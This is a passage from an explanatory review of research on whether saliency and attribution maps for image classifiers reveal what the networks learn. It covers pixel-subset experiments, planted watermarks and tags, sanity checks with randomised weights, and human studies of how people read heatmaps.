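An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, with changes computed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Carter and colleagues stress that their subsets are different, because every visible pixel keeps its original colour. They also note that the new networks were trained on masked photographs and then classified masked photographs outside the training set. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of CIFAR-10, which a network can use to score well on the benchmark.

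The second argument is weaker than it looks, for the same reason that L2X could identify a digit from one pixel. The search keeps pixels that support the class the original network predicted, and that prediction is usually correct. The choice of pixels may therefore pass on the prediction, and a new network trained on many such choices could learn the code. Carter and colleagues trained networks on each other's subsets, and the results fit this explanation:

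| Network that selected the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels. A ResNet20 is right 92.5 per cent of the time when given the whole photograph, but 94.9 per cent when given only 51 pixels selected by a ResNet18, a more accurate network. The simplest explanation is that the ResNet20 has learned to recover the ResNet18's prediction. The researchers instead conclude from these figures that the subsets contain no features specific to one model.

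But networks that hadn't trained on the selections could make little use of them. When the researchers gave one ResNet18's subsets to another ResNet18, trained from a different starting point, it reached 25.8 per cent accuracy. A ResNet20 reached 29.2 per cent and a VGG16 27.5 per cent. An evaluator trained on random masks, like EVAL-X, would help separate the evidence in the pixels themselves from the evidence in which pixels were selected.

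The random subsets avoid this problem, because no model selected them. Networks trained on 51 random pixels per photograph were right about half the time, five times as often as guessing. Hooker and colleagues had already found that a retrained classifier does well on ImageNet with a random tenth of the pixels. Carter and colleagues got similar results with the network Inception v3, which scored 64.5 per cent with a random tenth, 71.4 per cent with a selected tenth and 77.2 per cent with full photographs. It is unclear how much of the information in these scattered pixels people would miss, because the volunteers saw only selected CIFAR-10 pixels. A random tenth of an ImageNet photograph is also almost 9,000 pixels, which may be enough to show a person the outline of an object.

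On ImageNet, an average of 9 per cent of an image's pixels was enough for Inception v3 to be 90 per cent confident. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, these pixels clustered along the borders of the image, although the object that determines the label is often near the centre. For a pizza, they lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a traffic light they were in the sky, and for a giant panda they included bamboo.

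A person can make sense of bamboo once a map highlights it, so some of these subsets are meaningful. Their location also depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster gradient search produced subsets closer to the edges than the full search did. One network's pixels clustered along the bottom border because of how the full search broke ties, and the cluster moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. The ImageNet result shows that border pixels can be enough for a confident answer, but not that the network normally relies on them more than on the object.

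Carter and colleagues also warn that when a model relies on pixels that look like nonsense, an explanation method that favours neat, object-shaped maps could convince people that the model works as intended. This warning holds even if some of the accuracy comes from a code.

### Predictive patterns too faint to see

The line between adversarial changes and real patterns is also blurred. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered training photographs imperceptibly until a classifier assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled the photographs with that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, who might see an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "cat".

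A new classifier trained on this dataset still did far better than guessing on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. In the version of the experiment with randomly chosen new classes, a photograph's visible content gave no clue to its new label, so the classifier must have learned from the tiny changes. Those changes must resemble patterns in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because they predict the class in ordinary data but a very small alteration can reverse them.

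The consequences are more serious in medical imaging. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Radiologists know of no visible sign that would allow this prediction. Body-mass index and the distribution of diseases predicted race only slightly better than chance, so neither explains the result.

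Saliency maps didn't help much, because they singled out no part of the anatomy that could account for the predictions. The ability to make these predictions remained when the researchers covered parts of the image, and when they filtered out fine detail or coarse structure. The information seems to be spread over the whole image. If so, a map that highlights no particular place may be accurate and still give a radiologist nothing to look for.

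*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) later provided part of an explanation. It shows that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects what such networks predict about race. Lotter suggests that other factors probably contribute too. He found the link by changing the images and measuring how the predictions changed, an effect that a heatmap of an unchanged image cannot measure.

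### Where, but not what

A map can highlight one clear region that contains a colour, a texture and an outline without showing which of them affected the score, and that may be what a person most needs to know. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, describe this as the difficulty of identifying "what" features drive a decision.

An image with two pixels, of brightness 3 and 1, is enough to show the problem. One model measures brightness by adding the two values, which gives 4. Another measures contrast by subtracting the second value from the first, which gives 2. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives (3, 1) for the first model and (3, −1) for the second. A display that drops the sign draws the same map for both. If someone brightens each pixel by 1, the first model's score rises by 2 and the second's stays the same, but nobody could predict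 that difference from the map.

Keeping the signs would distinguish these two models. But in a real network, the effect of a pixel depends on thousands of other pixels, and a person would have to look at a field of positive and negative scores and work out that the network responds to, say, stripes of a certain width.

Some properties have no location at all. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, name colour and contrast as general attributes of an image that can influence a classifier but that a saliency map can't usually highlight directly. Suppose a model's score is simply the average brightness of n pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives pixel i a score of

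$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{x_i}{n}$$

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. The map is then a dimmed copy of the photograph. These scores are correct and satisfy completeness, but a white dog on a dark lawn will stand out in the map, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model recognised the dog.

### Planting a signal

In ordinary data, nobody knows for certain which features a model uses, so it is hard to tell whether an unhelpful attribution map is inaccurate or just difficult to understand. Several researchers have therefore planted a signal in the training data and checked whether the maps highlight it.

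Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell the two backgrounds apart 97 per cent of the time with no animal present. The researchers used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical, to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that attributed the prediction entirely to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, which was weighted by the attributions for the background alone.

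Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the ideal map may be wrong. They found that a model trained on this dataset can be highly accurate with either the animals or the backgrounds alone, so there is no reason to give the background all the credit.

In their own test, the researchers took photographs of two bird species, relabeled each one positive or negative by coin toss, and then altered part of every photograph labeled positive. The alteration was a watermark, a blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Since the birds no longer predict the label, a network can be accurate only if it uses the alteration. The network may also use the alteration's absence, so the researchers counted credit in the same region of the unaltered photographs as correct too.

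Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95 per cent accurate. Almost all the credit in the attribution maps for these networks should have fallen inside the altered region, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69 per cent of its credit in regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture on average, where a random map would have put about 40 per cent. The methods often did better when the clue was the presence of a watermark rather than its absence.

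Zhou and colleagues also made the alterations fainter or stronger. Only SHAP with watermarks responded consistently, giving more credit to watermarks that were easier to see. A developer needs more help with the faint ones, since the obvious ones can be seen without a map.

When the model used a change in hue or brightness, the maps often failed to mark the right region. The information may therefore have been missing from the maps, so it would be premature to blame readers.

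### A tag, some stripes and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both the maps and the people who use them. In one task, networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to every training image from one group. To check whether a network relied on that signal, they added it to images from other groups. They counted a network as faulty if this changed the prediction to the expected group more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if no signal did so more than 10 per cent of the time.

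They then made three comparisons with SSIM, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The next table gives the range for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network and the signal's true location | 0.65–0.67 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Faulty and normal network, images without the signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.24–0.29 |
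| Faulty and normal network, images with the signal | 0.51–0.55 | 0.47–0.49 |

The first comparison measures whether a map marks a signal that the developer already suspects. The maps marked the tag fairly well but the blur badly, even though the blur has a specific location, the background. However, the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same blur comparison, which makes the low blur scores less certain.

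The second comparison represents a developer who doesn't know about the signal and has only clean images. If the two networks' maps look alike, the developer gets no warning from them. The similarity was weak on the researchers' scale, so the maps differed. But a developer with one suspect network has no normal one to compare it with, and two normal networks might also produce different maps. Guided backpropagation, the fourth method, marked the tag better than the others, but on clean images its maps for the two networks were much more alike, with a score of 0.75.

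In the third comparison, which concerns false alarms, the maps of a normal network looked moderately similar to those of a faulty one when a tag was present. The normal network's maps also resembled the tag's location, with scores of 0.46 to 0.56 for the three methods in the table, even though adding a tag hardly ever changed the network's predictions. A highlighted tag is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on it.

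The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. TCAV, one of the aids, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that someone defines with example pictures. The table shows median ratings.

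| Aid | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People without a warning rated the faulty model one point lower with SmoothGrad than with predictions alone, so the maps had some effect. But their rating of 3 was only the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an aid led people to clearly reject the faulty model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. TCAV can test for a tag only after someone has thought of tags and collected examples.

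The study collected recommendations, and the published ratings combine the different signals. These ratings can't show how many people noticed a signal, or whether the tag was easier to find than the stripes or the blur.

The 2020 study included a similar test with 54 people, using a planted signal that everyone recognises, the image background. The model that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most people said the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the model, and the group as a whole rejected it less firmly than one trained on mislabelled photographs, which they judged mainly by its wrong predictions. (Programs given dog-breed saliency maps also struggled to detect mislabelled training data.) Adebayo and colleagues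 take this as a sign that a map can reveal a fault without leading people to a reliable decision.

### Can people forecast what the model will do?

Alqaraawi and colleagues measured simulatability with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. They could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each one.

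People who saw the maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Over 14 questions, the difference is less than one extra correct answer per person. The maps didn't make people any more confident.

Participants also wrote down what they thought the network was sensitive to. When they saw maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6 per cent when they didn't. Background and colour came up less often. The researchers suspect that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast, which could be what made the network fail. They didn't test whether contrast mattered to this network, so this is only a possible reason for the small benefit.

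Participants' forecasts were right about 79 per cent of the time when the network had correctly recognised the animal, but less than half the time when it had made a mistake. They expected the network to be correct in about two-thirds of cases, but it was correct in only 6 of the 14. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, because there was hardly any evidence to show. The map has no way to mark that an ear is missing or hidden, though a person can notice it.

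Colin and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,150 people and three tasks. In the first, a network separated huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. The second was to classify leaves, which is hard for untrained people. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified.

In each of three training sessions, participants saw five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, an explanation. After each session, they predicted the network's answers to seven new images without explanations. They could look back at the training examples while predicting. One group saw a map of what tends to catch the eye in an image, computed without the network. This tested whether any heatmap would help by making people pay more attention. The table gives accuracy after the third session.

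| Aid during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Eye-catching regions | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points, and the uninformative map didn't help. This is much better evidence that attributions help people than the hotel-review study, where random highlights helped almost as much as real ones. The gains were smaller on leaves, and no method made much difference on ImageNet.

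Heatmaps suit the husky task unusually well. When the map highlights the background instead of the animal, anyone can recognize the snow, and the rule "snow means wolf" carries over to new photographs. But when a network confuses two similar objects, the maps for both answers may highlight the same object, and the viewer still has to guess which detail made the difference.

Colin and colleagues report that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people. Measures of how complex a map looked and how hard it was to identify what the highlighted area contributed predicted failure better. Faithfulness can't make up for not knowing what that area contributed, though the comparison covers only a few methods and three tasks.

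Some later methods are meant to supply it. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns and illustrates each with pieces of images that strongly produce it. A heatmap then shows where each pattern occurs in a new photograph. CRAFT significantly improved people's predictions on two of the same three tasks. Fel and Colin worked on both papers, so a test by another group would make the result more convincing.

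## What do people read into explanations that is not there?

People who can't tell what a highlighted area contributed may still draw a conclusion about it. For example, when a map outlines a bird and the network answers "bird", people naturally conclude that the network recognised the bird. They can be wrong because the map reflects the photograph more than the network, or because the map is accurate but doesn't support that conclusion.

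### Maps that outlast the model

A map that describes a network should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute a map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights closest to the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
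3. Continue towards the input, one block of layers at a time, until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network lost its learned weights. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same throughout, and so did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps.

With integrated gradients, the bird in one test photograph remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomised. A rank correlation that ignored the signs of the scores also showed that the maps were similar. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The map had changed a great deal, but a viewer who saw it without signs would hardly have noticed.

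The likely cause is that integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose four pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0, 8 and 9, the baseline is black, and the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 1 and −1 all along the path from the baseline to the photograph. The scores are then 0, 0, 8 and −9. Random weights might give gradients of −1, 3, −1 and 1, and so scores of 0, 0, −8 and 9. Every non-zero score has changed sign, but if the map shows only the size of each score, both maps are identical to the photograph.

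In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. A network can memorise such labels, but it learns nothing that helps with new images. The network's integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits still clearly showed the digit, although many attributions had changed sign. The researchers think an analyst could mistake such maps for real explanations.

They also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar. They showed that edges appear in the maps of a network with one layer of small filters because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filters are active, and this pattern changes at an edge but not across an even surface. They suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks. Since edges often outline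 the object that a viewer expects to matter, they warned of confirmation bias. The study had no participants, so it didn't measure how often people would be fooled.

### What does a failed check mean?

Similar maps from a trained and an untrained network could both be correct. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a map should highlight the digit whether or not the network has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task therefore distorted the original results.

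They designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. The maps of an untrained network highlighted both photographs, while those of the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, now passed, as did plain gradients.

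The evidence is mainly example maps for these two methods, but judging them by eye is less risky because the correct answer was known. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they argue that the check may be too weak to show which methods are better. A map of random numbers, drawn afresh for each network, would also pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly attributes failures to particular combinations of network, method and task.

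Their objection shows that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model, but it doesn't help someone looking at the map for an ordinary photograph with one object in the centre. If the map would look the same without training, its sensible appearance is no evidence that training worked.

Researchers still use the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified existing methods so that their maps kept less of the photograph's structure after randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to its own maps.

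### Watermarks that the network doesn't need

In a well-known example from 2019, a saliency map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark appeared mostly on one class, and researchers took the map as evidence that the network had learned to use it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps would also highlight a watermark that did not help classify the images.

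The researchers made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the same translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had it, so it gave no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each set.

Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks trained on the second set scored 0.89 with or without watermarks in the test images.

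If a map reveals what a network has learned, the watermark should receive much more importance in the first group of networks than in the second. But in both groups, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't. The next table shows how much of the variation in that importance each factor explains across the two groups. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, and deconvolution is a method related to guided backpropagation.

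| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark informative during training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon version | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 67% | 3% |

When the researchers included the networks trained without watermarks, the watermark's presence still accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation. Those networks gave the watermark more importance than the other networks did.

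An explanation that highlights a watermark can still be faithful. Suppose one pixel shows a dog under a watermark and has a brightness of 3 + 2 = 5, while another shows only the watermark and has a brightness of 2. A network can recover the dog's brightness by subtracting the second pixel from the first. With a black baseline, the pixels' attribution scores are 5 and −2. The second pixel gets a nonzero score because the network uses it, even though that pixel alone contains no information about the dog. The watermark did affect the calculation, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude that the network treats it as a sign of a dog.

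Clark and colleagues doubt that this kind of correction explains their results. If it did, networks trained with an uninformative watermark should have given it more importance than networks trained without one, but they gave it less. An unfamiliar watermark could also disturb a network, and the score of the networks trained without watermarks did fall slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half of the test images had one.

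The strongest evidence that the maps follow the image comes from changing how the image is stored without changing how it looks. Software normally stores black as 0 and white as 1. The researchers reversed this and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as before. With Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP, the watermark now reduced the importance of its area instead of increasing it. The same happened with integrated gradients in two of the three groups. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, so they probably respond more to its edges than to its brightness.

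With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients can't highlight pixels stored as 0, so reversing the stored pixel values shifts this limitation from black pixels to white ones. A second experiment, with photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for overall lightness. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness when test images were brighter, whether or not lightness had predicted the class during training.

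The study removed the signs from all scores and averaged the scores over the colours. In the sanity checks, the signs of the integrated gradients scores changed when the network lost its trained weights, so signed scores might have separated the groups better. The researchers also tested only one type of network, with each method's default settings.

Even without signs, there was a small but statistically clear difference between an informative and an uninformative watermark. A program could probably detect it by comparing averages over many images, but a person looking at one map would see a bright watermark either way.

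### Picture or caption?

The Clark study had no human participants, but an earlier experiment with text on images did. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) reported it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in another it was always a random word. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

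To find out whether the picture or the caption mattered more, the researchers tested the networks on photographs without captions. High accuracy suggested that a network relied mainly on the picture. This was true of all the networks for cabs, but for cucumbers it depended on how reliable the captions had been.

Fifty people on Mechanical Turk then each looked at maps from one of two networks. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task they saw four photographs with maps, rated the importance of the picture and the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence.

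People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For images of cabs, they rated the caption as more important to the network trained with correct captions, although the picture mattered more.

The results varied around the average. Whenever the maps from one method led people to the right answer, the maps from the other did not, and participants couldn't have known which method to trust for a given network and class.

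This experiment can't show whether people misread the maps or the maps lacked the answer, because nobody trained a program on the same maps. Lettering has sharp edges and strong contrast, so the captions may have stood out for the same reasons as the watermark. The correct answers were also approximate, since a network that does well without captions might still use them when they are present. In either case, the participants' confidence is a problem because it didn't indicate which answers were right.

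### Worse guesses with maps than without

Comparing people who see maps with people who don't gives more direct evidence of harm. For *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) chose ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified. Participants saw a photograph with its correct label and tried to pick the network's wrong label from five options. The other four were random ImageNet classes.

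One group also saw five maps for each photograph. Three showed the most important 20, 40 or 50 per cent of the image, and the other two came from Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81 per cent without maps and 73 per cent with them. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and most participants took part in both.

Shen and Huang corrected both problems in a second experiment, which used the same 200 photographs in each condition and separate groups of people. Accuracy fell from 73 per cent without maps to 63 per cent with them. The researchers had sorted the network's errors by their probable cause, and the effect differed between causes:

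| Probable cause of the network's error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The wrong class looks similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the background or setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The dataset's own label is wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Nearly all of the overall drop came from photographs in which the wrong class looked similar to the right one. Without maps, people could do well on these photographs by choosing the option that most resembled the object, since the other options were random. The maps may have drawn them away from this strategy. For the first two causes, where knowing the location should help most, people did slightly better with maps, but the differences were not statistically significant.

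It isn't clear that participants drew a false conclusion from the maps. They earned five cents per photograph and had to work through five maps with explanatory text, so some may have been overloaded or lost patience. Showing another group five random maps would have helped to distinguish the effect of misleading maps from that of a cluttered page. The researchers also suggest that the methods may work poorly when the classifier has made a mistake.

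The drop may differ in size on other tasks. In the larger study by Colin and colleagues, attributions made little difference on ImageNet photographs, though participants saw explanations only while learning.

### Colour over words

Software usually shows how important each word in a text was by colouring its background, so a long word gets a larger area of colour than a short one with the same score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked people to rate how important words had been to a model. Irrelevant properties such as word length influenced the ratings, even though the colour already showed each word's importance. Using bar charts instead reduced some of the distortion, as did adjusting the colours to compensate.

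Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colour of a neighbouring word also changed people's ratings of a word whose own score was the same. The effect depended on whether the neighbour was on the left or right, and on whether the two words formed a phrase. People may be reading the phrase as a unit, which is sensible for language but wrong when the method scored each word separately.

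Both studies concern the most basic step, reading the score itself. A viewer can misread it even if the attribution is perfectly faithful, but a program that receives the numbers can't.

### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

People can also read the scores correctly and then infer too much. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025) tested whether 200 people could distinguish the information an explanation contains from what it leaves unspecified. Lists of feature importance were among the easiest explanations to understand, but people also tended to draw unsupported conclusions from them and were overconfident when they did.

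Several people in the furniture pilot took a positive SHAP score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more, but the score doesn't show whether it would. A person can understand the list of scores, make a reasonable guess about what it leaves out, and still end up with a false belief about the model.

### Would people notice a bad map?

If people recognised poor explanations, they could ignore them. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 participants who estimated people's ages from photographs. Most saw a model's estimate before giving their own, and some also saw one of three kinds of map:

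- A "strong" map came from the model that made the estimate, and mainly highlighted the face.
- A "spurious" map came from another model, trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on age, and often highlighted the background as well.
- A "random" map had nothing to do with any model and highlighted an area near the edge of the photograph.

All three groups saw estimates from the same good model, so only the quality of the maps differed. Participants then rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 7.

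| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Model's estimate | 8.4 | – |
| Estimate and strong map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The ratings fell as the maps got worse, so people noticed a difference, but even the random maps scored above the middle of the scale. One participant described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model had done a poor job of finding the face but accepted its age estimates because they sounded about right.

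Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's answers were to the model's estimates. None of the maps changed it significantly compared with showing the estimate alone, but a sizeable effect is still possible. The confidence intervals are wide enough that strong maps could have brought people up to 1.08 years closer to the model, and random maps could have moved them up to 1.48 years further away. The larger figure is about 40 per cent of the average gap between people and the model.

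It was also sensible here to dismiss a random map and keep trusting the model, because its estimates were good and the researchers had told most participants how accurate it was. The result would be more worrying if the map had revealed a real fault in the model that made the estimates. In the planted-signal studies described earlier, the maps did come from the faulty model, and some people still recommended it.

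Other research on trust is divided. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were wrong, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered it. They point out that a person can trust a system without understanding how it works, so their own experiment measured what people learned from explanations of varying quality.

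### Maps that are slightly in the wrong place

Baer and colleagues showed their 200 participants irregular curves of 200 points rather than photographs, because people can often guess the answer for a photograph without help. Each curve belonged to class A if it contained a particular peak 30 points wide, and to class B if it contained a valley instead. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the important one was hard to find without a heatmap.

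A fully correct heatmap highlighted all of the important stretch of the curve. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of that stretch. The colours and general appearance stayed the same. Participants predicted a simulated classifier's answers for 20 curves with feedback, then for another 20 without it, and finally described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

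| Overlap | Average accuracy | Named the pattern | Named something else | Named no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

People were clearly less accurate at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than with correct heatmaps (100 per cent). They did little better than guessing at both of these levels, with no meaningful difference between the two. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. Among people who saw correct heatmaps, some were right nearly every time, while others stayed close to 50 per cent. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody was right more than 75 per cent of the time.

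People only partly noticed the decline. With correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the system worked; 40 per cent still agreed in the 70 per cent group, and 37 per cent in the 55 per cent group. These ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly little or not at all otherwise, so participants' sense of understanding was least informative when the explanations were poor.

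The descriptions give the clearest evidence of false beliefs. Even with correct heatmaps, 31 of 51 people named something the classifier didn't use, such as the overall trend of the curve or the position of the highlighted area, which was random with respect to the class. Across all groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the curve beneath it.

Of the 23 participants who predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers correctly with correct heatmaps, nine named the wrong pattern and two named none. These 11 may have learned to recognise the right shape without being able to describe it. The question also asked for a pattern, which could have encouraged people to guess.

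A displaced heatmap still holds useful information, because the important stretch always begins under the highlighted area or continues into it. A program that had learned about the displacement could search on both sides, but the researchers didn't test one. They also had no group without heatmaps, so they can't say whether the displaced ones misled people or just didn't help. Accuracy alone might not settle this, because people without a heatmap would probably have scored close to 50 per cent on such curves, and people who looked in the wrong place would have scored about the same.

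## What can software extract from attributions, and what can no reader extract?

Most participants in these studies looked at one map at a time. Software can compare thousands of maps, and it can use exact scores that a coloured picture shows only roughly. Researchers have used these abilities to find faults in classifiers, detect tampered images, and show that explanations can leak private data. However, the scores don't contain the answers to some questions about a model.

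### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, wanted to know which strategies a classifier uses across a whole dataset. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, works as follows:

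1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses. The researchers used LRP.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group the maps by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Check how distinct the groups are. The clustering produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump from one to the next is a sign of well-separated groups.
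5. Have a person inspect the groups.

They applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The horse maps fell into four groups. Maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding scene. Maps in the remaining two highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. One of these two groups contained portrait pictures and the other landscape pictures, probably because the tag's position differs between them.

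This is the watermark example that prompted the experiments by Clark and colleagues, and here the evidence includes tests on edited photographs as well as the maps. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier's confidence in its answer fell sharply, while that of a deep network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

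The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so the aeroplane photographs better demonstrate what clustering adds. The deep network accepted only square images, so software padded the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes, but found it using SpRAy. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

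A group shows only that its attribution maps look alike. If a method highlights any tag with sharp edges, photographs with tags could form a group even when the network ignores the tags, so the person inspecting the groups still needs to test each suspicion by changing the images.

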